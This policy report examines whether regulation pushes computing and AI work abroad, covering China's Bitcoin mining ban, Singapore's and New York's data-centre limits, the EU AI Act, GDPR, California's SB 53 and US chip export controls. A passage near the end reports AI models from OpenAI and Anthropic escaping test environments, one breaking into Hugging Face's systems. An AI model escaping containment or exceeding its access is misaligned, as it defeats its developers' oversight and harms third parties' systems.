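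Britain welcomed stem cell researchers. Its three main parties all supported the research, and it opened a £16.5 million stem cell centre in Cambridge with Pedersen as director, according to Hunter's *UK to open stem cell center*. Allied governments that shared Washington's worries about AI might agree to similar limits, which would close the easiest route for people who wanted to leave. If they did not, they could offer AI researchers far more than they offered stem cell scientists, because the AI industry is worth so much more.

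If allies joined the AI controls, the remaining destinations would be less attractive to most researchers. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped to predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin. The number of researchers who would leave AI companies for China would therefore depend heavily on how many have ties to the country.

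## Bans on computing sites in China, Singapore and New York

Roger Pedersen restarted his stem cell work in Cambridge with £1 million, but a large AI data centre costs billions of dollars and can draw as much electricity as a city. A government might therefore expect to restrict such sites without losing them to other countries. Since 2019, China, Singapore and the state of New York have each restricted large computing sites. China ordered Bitcoin miners to switch off machines that were already running, while Singapore and New York only held up new construction.

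### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the currency's network pays new coins for correct guesses. Most miners work together in pools, whose connection records show roughly where the machines are.

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, before the government acted. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found that the computing power used for mining worldwide fell by 38 per cent in June, when the crackdown peaked. That was roughly China's share at the time, which suggests that Chinese miners all stopped at once.

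Bitcoin's computing power reached its lowest point on 27 June and had almost returned to its earlier level by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By then, the mining was being done in different places.

| Share of worldwide mining (per cent) | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
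| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Everywhere else | 29.0 | 46.5 | 27.9 |

Miners measure computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, mostly in states with cheap electricity, such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Mining in Kazakhstan reached 27 EH/s in October 2021, but then electricity ran short, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had only about 15 EH/s, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

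The zero reported for China's mining in August was misleading. In September the figure jumped to 30 EH/s, and the Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could build so many hidden sites in a month. They think many Chinese miners never stopped, but connected through foreign servers so that their machines appeared to be abroad. The August records, for instance, placed about 9 per cent of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where there was little evidence of any.

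### How much mining leaked abroad

These figures allow a rough estimate of the leakage rate. Before the ban, worldwide computing power was about 194 EH/s. China had 46 per cent of this, or about 89 EH/s, and other countries had about 105 EH/s. In January 2022 the total was about 188 EH/s, of which China had 40 and other countries 148.

leakage rate = (148 − 105) ÷ (89 − 40) = 43 ÷ 49 ≈ 88 per cent

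If China's share had already slipped to 38 per cent by June, the same calculation gives 82 per cent.

Both figures attribute all the growth outside China to the ban, but some of it would have happened anyway. American mining had already grown by two-thirds between January and June 2021. If mining outside China would have grown by 20 per cent without the ban, the ban caused only 22 of the 43 EH/s, and leakage falls to 45 per cent. The estimate also depends on its end date. Worldwide computing power reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022, and using that total would put leakage far above 100 per cent, mainly because the industry was growing.

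The true figure was probably still high. The Bitcoin network pays out a fixed number of coins, however many machines compete for them. When 38 per cent of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine could expect about 1.6 times as many coins once the network had adjusted. This gave people with cheap electricity anywhere in the world a reason to install more machines, whether or not the machines came from China. Some of the growth therefore came from other machines replacing those that had shut down, although Rauchs thought the quick partial recovery in July and August suggested that Chinese owners had also shipped equipment abroad.

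Hidden Bitcoin mining has continued in China since the 2021 ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent, the third largest in the world. The company bases its estimates on pool records, machine sales and use of mining software. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity in provinces such as Xinjiang and to a surplus of data centres. According to Philpot, the share had fallen to 12.2 per cent by mid-2026, partly because of enforcement in Xinjiang. That is still about 115 EH/s, more than the whole Chinese industry had before the ban. Newer machines need less than half as much electricity for the same work, so the hidden industry probably uses less power than the old one.

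Whether the ban succeeded depends on what the government wanted. Chinese officials gave financial risk and energy use at home as their reasons, and a hidden industry with an eighth of the world's mining is a smaller problem on both counts than an open one with nearly half. The ban failed as a climate measure. The Cambridge researchers cite a study suggesting that it made Bitcoin's carbon footprint worse, because miners who left China lost access to its hydropower.

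### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore, already South-East Asia's main data centre hub, stopped releasing state land for new data centres and stopped companies from building them on land owned by JTC, the state's industrial landlord. Data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020, and nearly all of that electricity came from natural gas, which made the industry's growth hard to reconcile with Singapore's climate targets. Existing data centres carried on as before, so companies did not have to move equipment, but those that wanted to expand had to decide where to build next.

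In July 2022 Singapore's government began to accept applications for new data centres again. It offered about 60 megawatts (MW) in total and limited each project to between 10 and 30 MW. A site could draw no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computers. A year later the government awarded about 80 MW to Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more, when the country already had about 1,400 MW.

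Meanwhile, data centres spread through Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 the research company DC Byte counted around 1,600 MW, of which a few hundred were in operation and the rest were under construction or planned.

Singapore's pause on new data centres explains some of the building in Johor. GDS announced a campus there in 2021, when it could not build in Singapore. A data centre in Johor can serve Singaporean customers with a delay of a few thousandths of a second. But Johor also had land at a fraction of Singapore's price and cheaper electricity, and would have attracted data centres even without the pause.

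Comparing Johor with Kuala Lumpur helps to separate these causes. Kuala Lumpur has the same electricity tariff as Johor, and its land is also much cheaper than Singapore's. It began the decade with far more data centres, yet Johor overtook it within about four years. Cheap land and power therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Johor's position next to Singapore must have mattered a great deal. That advantage did not depend entirely on the pause, because Singapore is short of land and power regardless of government policy.

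The amounts suggest that the pause contributed less to Johor's boom than rising demand did. If Singapore would otherwise have added 100 MW a year, the pause stopped 300 MW over three years. Even if all of that moved to Johor, a leakage rate of 100 per cent, it would make up less than a fifth of the 1,600 MW there. The largest investments also came in 2023 and 2024, after Singapore had resumed approvals, when demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Some of the new customers were Chinese companies looking for chips that American rules kept out of China.

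This calculation understates Singapore's influence because it leaves out the tight rationing that replaced the pause. Companies that could not get one of the few permits after 2022 also had reason to build in Johor. Nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without limits, so the effect of the rationing is hard to estimate.

Singapore achieved its immediate aim of controlling the growth of electricity use at home. But the data centres built in Malaysia instead probably did more harm to the climate than they would have done in Singapore, because Malaysia's grid relies heavily on coal. Johor has since restricted data centres too, and in 2024 its officials reported rejecting almost 30 per cent of applications, largely to protect water and power supplies.

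### New York's permit ban

New York's legislature passed a one-year ban on state permits for large new data centres on 4 June 2026. It covered sites with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill and instead signed a narrower order, Executive Order 62, on 14 July. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) sets out its terms:

- The state's environmental agency must stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding data centres that can use 50 MW or more.
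- The order covers applications already under way, unless the agency had declared them complete before 14 July.
- Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, and so are permits from local governments.
- The pause lasts until the state's energy regulator finishes a study of the industry's environmental effects.

The order sets no deadline for the study, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), although news reports described a pause of up to a year. The firm adds that projects needing only local permits can go ahead. The regulator must hold a conference on connecting data centres to the grid by the end of 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027. Lawmakers who think the order is too weak still want Governor Hochul to sign their bill, which was on its way to her in early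 December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

Critics immediately predicted that data centres would move elsewhere. AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026) argues that companies will build every gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) that New York refuses in Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid. More than 8 GW of those requests arrived in 2025.

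The queue for grid connections is a poor measure of what the order stopped, because developers often apply in several places before choosing one, and many of the projects never go ahead. New York had almost no large data centres when Hochul signed the order, according to the headline of Izaguirre's report, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) suggests a smaller effect, of $10 billion, although halted projects may resume later.

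The best-documented projects have neither closed nor moved. Plug Power, a hydrogen company, agreed to sell land in an industrial park in western New York to Stream Data Centers for $142 million. The day after the order, Plug Power's chief executive said that the sale would go ahead, with a final deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). This is the seller's account, and the buyer has not yet had to complete the purchase.

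TeraWulf, a Bitcoin mining company that now also builds AI data centres, wants to build a 300 MW site beside Cayuga Lake in the town of Lansing. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported in July that the state moratorium would affect the plan, but campaigners against the site were still unsure in November whether it applied. That month the town board voted 3 to 2 for its own ban, according to the campaigners' release, *VICTORY* (2026). TeraWulf responded with a petition from landowners, which could leave the board one vote short. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) describes the company still presenting the project to residents in December.

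TeraWulf also has a large project in Kentucky, where it agreed to lease a data centre to Anthropic for 20 years in a deal worth $19 billion. Skibell's report on the deal, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (2026), appeared a week before Hochul signed New York's order, so the deal cannot have been a response to it.

Five months is too short to measure leakage in an industry that takes years to plan and build a site. If New York's developers leave, most will probably go to other American states, which have the same chip suppliers, customers and federal law. Star scientists moved between states far more readily than inventors moved between countries, and data centres should follow the same pattern. New York's ban will therefore provide better evidence about bans by single states than about a federal ban, which would also apply in Virginia, Texas and Georgia.

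### What makes compute mobile and what ties it down

The equipment is easy to move. Mining machines and AI chips are standard products that work in any suitable building, and AI chips are so valuable for their weight that air freight adds little to their cost. Owners also have a strong reason to keep the equipment running, because each year in storage wastes about a fifth of the price of a chip with a five-year useful life.

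Finding a site with power for the chips is harder. Mining sites need cheap power, cooling and a modest internet connection, and miners can tolerate interruptions. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) describes mining as unusually mobile because it could use seasonal electricity or electricity that nobody else wanted. AI data centres have contracts with customers and must run almost continuously. Ethan Vera, the chief operating officer of the mining services company Luxor, told Philpot that miners can switch off instantly when power is short, which AI sites cannot yet do.

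Mining is also easy to divide among sites because each machine guesses on its own. A thousand machines earn as much in ten sheds as in one. Chips that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, so they work best in one place or in a few places joined by very fast links. The 43 EH/s that appeared outside China by January 2022 needed roughly 2 GW of electricity, assuming about 50 joules for every trillion guesses. Miners found most of that power in the United States, where they could divide it among sites in Georgia, Texas, Kentucky and other states. An AI company replacing a 1 GW training site would need half as much power, but in a single region.

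Few countries have that much to spare. Paraguay has the largest mining industry outside the United States, Russia and China, with about 44 EH/s. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is reasonable for newer machines, the whole industry would use about 0.9 GW. To power one very large campus, an AI company would have to take over every mine in Paraguay, then rebuild the sites and connect them.

Mining companies' behaviour also suggests that power is the scarcest part. According to Philpot, listed miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and some are converting their sites. They already have land and grid connections, which a new developer might wait years to get. These conversions could also help an AI company leave a country, since a former mining site abroad would be one of the quickest places to restart.

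Johor had cheap land, a willing government and eager customers, and still needed about three years to bring a few hundred megawatts into use. Companies can sometimes build faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, using gas turbines to make up for an inadequate grid connection. A company that already had chips and a willing host country could therefore move a medium-sized cluster within months. But moving chips out of the United States would require an export licence, and a company that left its chips behind would have to wait for new ones.

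Companies can avoid these obstacles by renting spare computing capacity abroad and using it remotely. A ban on computing sites doesn't prevent this unless it also covers the companies that use them. Under New York's order, for example, a company in Manhattan can still train a model in Texas.

Developers might also avoid the rule through its exemption for sites below 50 MW, and Davis Polk advises them to consider redesigning projects to qualify. New York counts neighbouring buildings as a single data centre, so the 300 MW Lansing project would have to be split across at least seven separate locations. Splitting a project this way might suit a company that answers users' questions from many small sites, but it would be awkward for one that trains frontier models.

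AI training sites are therefore much less mobile than mining machines once they are running. If a country shut them down, it could expect the work to take more than six months to recover abroad, and probably years for the largest sites. Unbuilt sites are far more mobile, because developers can change their plans at little cost. The AI industry is growing so quickly that most of the computing power it will use in a few years does not exist yet. A country that bans only new construction keeps its existing data centres, but it could lose much of the industry's growth over those years.

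## AI and privacy rules in Europe and California

A developer can avoid a ban on data centres by building elsewhere, but the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) apply based on what a company sells or trains, wherever it has its offices. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has worked in a similar way since it took effect in May 2018. Technology companies have often warned that laws like these would drive them or their engineers away, and the record is now long enough to compare those warnings with what the companies did.

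### OpenAI's remark about leaving Europe

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured Europe in May 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply, but "we will cease operations" if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not open to bargaining. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

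Altman was probably bargaining. In the same conversations he said he had heard that the EU would soften the draft. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had already lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and the final Act does not automatically class them that way.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also joined more than 180 organisations in signing a code on labelling AI-generated content (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

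### Two bills in California

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener answered that the industry had said the same about California's privacy law and had stayed. The bill would also have applied to any company doing business in California, even if it moved its headquarters elsewhere. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

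A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict than SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

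Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly once Newsom signed it. All three and Google are still headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, although some of the state's richest founders left over Proposition 40. Anthropic published its plan before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its plan required. OpenAI denied this.

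This is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a stricter law, such as SB 1047 would have been. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily, and the law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The possibility of OpenAI leaving California also arose for a reason unrelated to safety rules. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed moving out because of opposition to its corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied having any such plan. When the state's attorney general allowed the restructuring a month later, he announced that OpenAI had committed to staying.

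### Leaving, withholding and complying

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe these disputes as a game with a fixed order of moves. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, the government decides whether to tighten enforcement, and companies can finally withdraw from the market. The game has four possible outcomes in each country:

- The government makes no rule, because it sees little harm, thinks enforcement too costly or has come under the industry's influence.
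- Companies comply and adapt their products, usually because evasion would cost more or they fear tougher enforcement later.
- Some companies comply while others evade, and the government lacks the skills or the will to stop them.
- Companies withdraw, which keeps the rule intact but leaves the public without the product.

A company can withdraw by leaving a country altogether or by holding back a single product. Google left China in 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected mainland users to its Hong Kong site. It gave up most of a large market but did not have to move its main engineering teams, which were in California. Lancieri and colleagues also count Meta among the companies that left China, although China had blocked Facebook in 2009.

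In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. Those users would have had a stronger claim to European privacy rights if their contracts had stayed with the Irish company. Facebook could not do the same for users in the EU, because the GDPR protects them whichever company they deal with.

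Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe much more often than they have left.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
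| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excludes companies based in the EU | Uncertainty about European rules, according to Meta |

The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat their rivals. Microsoft also delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of that law, according to *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* from ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused any delay in the table, though Meta may have had them in mind.

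These delays caused very little work to relocate. The engineers who built Bard and Apple Intelligence were mostly outside the EU before the launch and stayed there. Europeans got the products several months late, and rivals already on sale in Europe, including ChatGPT, had less competition in the meantime.

Apple responded in the opposite way to the EU's charger rule, which required new phones to have a USB-C socket from December 2024. It put one in every iPhone 15 from September 2023, including those sold in countries with no such rule.

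### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this last pattern the Brussels effect. A jurisdiction with a large market sets a strict rule, and companies follow it everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate version for that market. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson applies Bradford's five conditions for this effect to AI rules made in California.

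1. The market has to be large compared with the alternatives, so that leaving it is expensive.
2. The government needs enough skilled staff and strong enough penalties to enforce the rule.
3. It has to want strict standards in the first place.
4. The target of the rule must be hard to move, as consumers usually are.
5. Making separate versions of the product must cost more than making one version that follows the strictest rule.

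AI companies often meet the last condition only in part. Changing a model's training data affects every copy, and training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. But a company can add a warning label, block a feature or hold back a whole product in individual countries at little cost, as Google and Apple did. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely for rules about how a model is trained than for rules about what the public may do with it. A company can also easily follow a rule on how long to wait before release in only one market.

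Josephson gave rules on personal data used in training, or risk-based rules like the EU's, about an 80 per cent chance of spreading from California in this way. Rules triggered by the amount of computing used in training got only a 20 per cent chance, partly because a developer could stop training early and release a weaker version below the threshold. SB 53 uses such a trigger, 10^26 operations, but it counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer that resumed training could still exceed the threshold. The law also avoids much of the problem of separate versions, because a safety plan published online in California is available everywhere.

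SB 53 may also spread because other governments copy it, which Bradford treats as a separate form of the effect. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York adopted a similar law that December. A federal bill, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The Frontier Act*, repeats several of SB 53's definitions almost word for word. If Congress passed it, a company could no longer avoid the rule by giving up its business in California.

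Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will become a worldwide standard soon. They describe four possible global outcomes, in which countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, agree on common rules, follow the rules of one powerful market, or split into separate AI industries. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for computing and training data while cooperating where it benefits them. In the meantime, companies can win concessions from governments that fear losing them. They say that the French company Mistral partly succeeded at this in the EU, and that technology companies influenced Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing the GDPR.

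### Why a new headquarters does not remove the duty

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, after this year's amendments, the AI Act still applies to providers that sell in the EU "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A company that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept selling in France would have the same duties as before, and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

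SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition does not mention where the developer is based or where it trains its models. The law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot fall below the $500 million threshold by splitting up. A developer with no business in California could still argue that the state has no authority over it. But the Supreme Court has given states considerable room to regulate what is sold within their borders. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, nearly all of them raised in other states.

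A company can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers, so the value of those customers limits what the EU can demand. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and makes €1.5 billion a year in profit from the EU. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €1.2 billion. Documentation and safety tests would cost far less than €1.5 billion a year, so the company would stay. If the EU demanded that the company stop training stronger models anywhere in the world, the cost could easily exceed €1.5 billion a year, and the company would do better to leave.

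The EU can do little about a company that doesn't want European customers. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Dutch fine, in 2024, was €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The GDPR applies to the company because it covers the monitoring of people in Europe, but regulators have found few assets there to seize.

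### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late.

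| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Labelling of deepfakes and disclosure by chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
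| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

The delays apply to systems that companies and public bodies use to make decisions about people, but the duties that matter most to frontier AI companies kept their original dates. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

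The AI Office has begun to use these powers and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In an open letter to EU leaders, researchers and campaign groups argue that the most demanding rules still depend on companies' own statements, and ask for the capacity to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Judged by Bradford's second condition, the EU has strong penalties but is short of staff to detect violations.

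### What the EU's privacy law did to investment

Investors can avoid a strict market without any company moving. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman tested whether they did so after the GDPR took effect. Their study, which *Marketing Science* published in 2021, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States before and after May 2018:

effect = (change in EU deals) − (change in American deals)

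In the working paper, which covered deals from July 2017 to September 2018, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. In the published version, the falls were largest among young companies that depended on data or sold to consumers, as one would expect if the privacy law was responsible.

The estimate covers only about four months after the law took effect, so it may include deals that investors postponed rather than cancelled. It could also exaggerate Europe's loss if money moved to the United States. If each side started with 100 deals and investors moved ten from Europe to America, Europe would lose 10 per cent of its deals, but the formula would give a fall of 20 per cent because the American total would also rise by ten. Leakage would be 100 per cent. If investors instead abandoned 20 European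 deals and made no extra American ones, the formula would give the same answer with no leakage.

In a later paper, the three economists found that the fall was greater when a company's lead investor was in another country. Foreign investors may find it harder to judge the cost of a new law, or may have more alternatives, and neither explanation requires founders to move.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. These withdrawals were far more numerous than the delays to AI products, although many of the apps had few users.

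Total investment in European technology companies grew from about $23 billion in 2018 to about $100 billion in 2021, according to the venture capital firm Atomico. That makes a lasting collapse very unlikely, but it doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, since investment in the United States also boomed and Europe could have grown more without the law.

It is too early for a comparable estimate of the AI Act's effects. The duties for general-purpose models started during a worldwide boom in AI investment, and the high-risk rules, which affect many more companies, have not started. The companies most affected by the Act are also largely American, so economists could not use American companies as an unaffected comparison group.

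### Does regulation help China?

ITIF argues that European rules weaken American companies and leave room for Chinese ones. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 full-time engineers. It also cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

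The burden on Meta is real but small, since 355 engineers were about half a per cent of its staff. The rise in the Chinese share followed the release of a cheap, capable model and was largest in developing countries, so it is poor evidence about the effect of European law. ITIF also says Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, but this overlooks China's strict rules on generative AI.

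Bradford instead attributes Europe's weakness in technology to a divided internal market, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent, all of which would remain if the EU repealed its digital laws. Abiri goes further, arguing that investment flows toward regulated markets. That is hard to reconcile with the results on the GDPR, and Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A company required to delete personal data gains nothing as obvious as the fuel it might save by cleaning up a factory.

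### Models that never go on sale

A rule that applies when a company sells a model may not cover a model the company uses only internally. Such a model could help the company's researchers build its successors, or cause harm if it escaped during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

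Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A recital, which guides interpretation of the law, also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally. But the recital makes an exception for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats that exception.

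Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, argues that using a model inside a company counts as putting it into service, while training and testing it beforehand do not. On that reading, the EU could regulate a model once OpenAI uses it to write code, but not while OpenAI is still testing it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the EU's AI Act.

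As early as December, the AI Office could open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents also escaped from tests, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, requiring large developers to plan for the risk that a model they use themselves will evade their oversight. They must also normally send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. But the law lets them decide how much risk to accept. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face also might not have to be reported, because a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury, catastrophic damage or a model deceiving its developer.

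Even if European courts read the AI Act broadly, the EU's ability to enforce it on an unreleased model will depend on the company's other sales in Europe. A laboratory funded only by investors or government contracts could ignore the AI Office, as Clearview has ignored European privacy regulators.

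## American controls on chips and on work for Chinese chipmakers

Unlike the EU's AI rules, American controls on AI chips can apply to companies that sell nothing in the United States, because nearly every advanced chip is made with American equipment or design software. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, what they can manufacture and whom they can employ.

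### How the rules reach foreign goods

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence from BIS to send any of the following to China:

- goods, software or technology in the United States, or of American origin wherever they are
- foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually a quarter
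- foreign goods that come directly from certain American technology, or from a factory whose main equipment does

Lawyers call the last of these the foreign direct product rule. It covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, because TSMC uses American tools. If a Chinese company orders an AI chip that exceeds a performance threshold, TSMC needs an American licence to ship it, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. BIS can cut off American goods to a company that ignores the rule, which would hurt a chipmaker far more than a fine.

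The controls still depend on chip manufacturers knowing who their customers are. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million AI processors that ended up with Huawei, which has been under American restrictions since 2019.

Controls on chipmaking equipment at first restricted American toolmakers more than their foreign competitors. A November 2024 report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes foreign toolmakers using the American controls to win Chinese customers. China accounted for 49 per cent of the Dutch company ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, although part of that came from Chinese factories stocking up before the rules tightened. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign equipment, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls, according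 to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The threat of American jurisdiction thus gave allies a reason to restrict their own toolmakers.

### Americans in Chinese chip companies

The October 2022 controls also covered work. BIS (2022) announced that "U.S. persons" would need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) notes that the rule, in force from 12 October, applies even when a transaction involves no goods under American control. An American in Shanghai could therefore break the law by helping a Chinese factory install a Chinese machine, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

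Fortune (2022) reported that week that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Many had been born in China, built careers in American chip companies and then returned to found or run Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The South China Morning Post found some at AMEC, which makes chip-etching machines.

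Companies reacted within days. Naura, another Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop working on its products. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

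On 28 October BIS issued guidance, summarised by JD Supra, that limited the rule to people who authorise, deliver or service restricted items and exempted clerical staff. A year later BIS made it easier for Americans to work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries, according to Mondaq. These changes left the rule mainly affecting Americans employed by Chinese companies, who could leave their jobs, move to work the rule did not cover, or change nationality.

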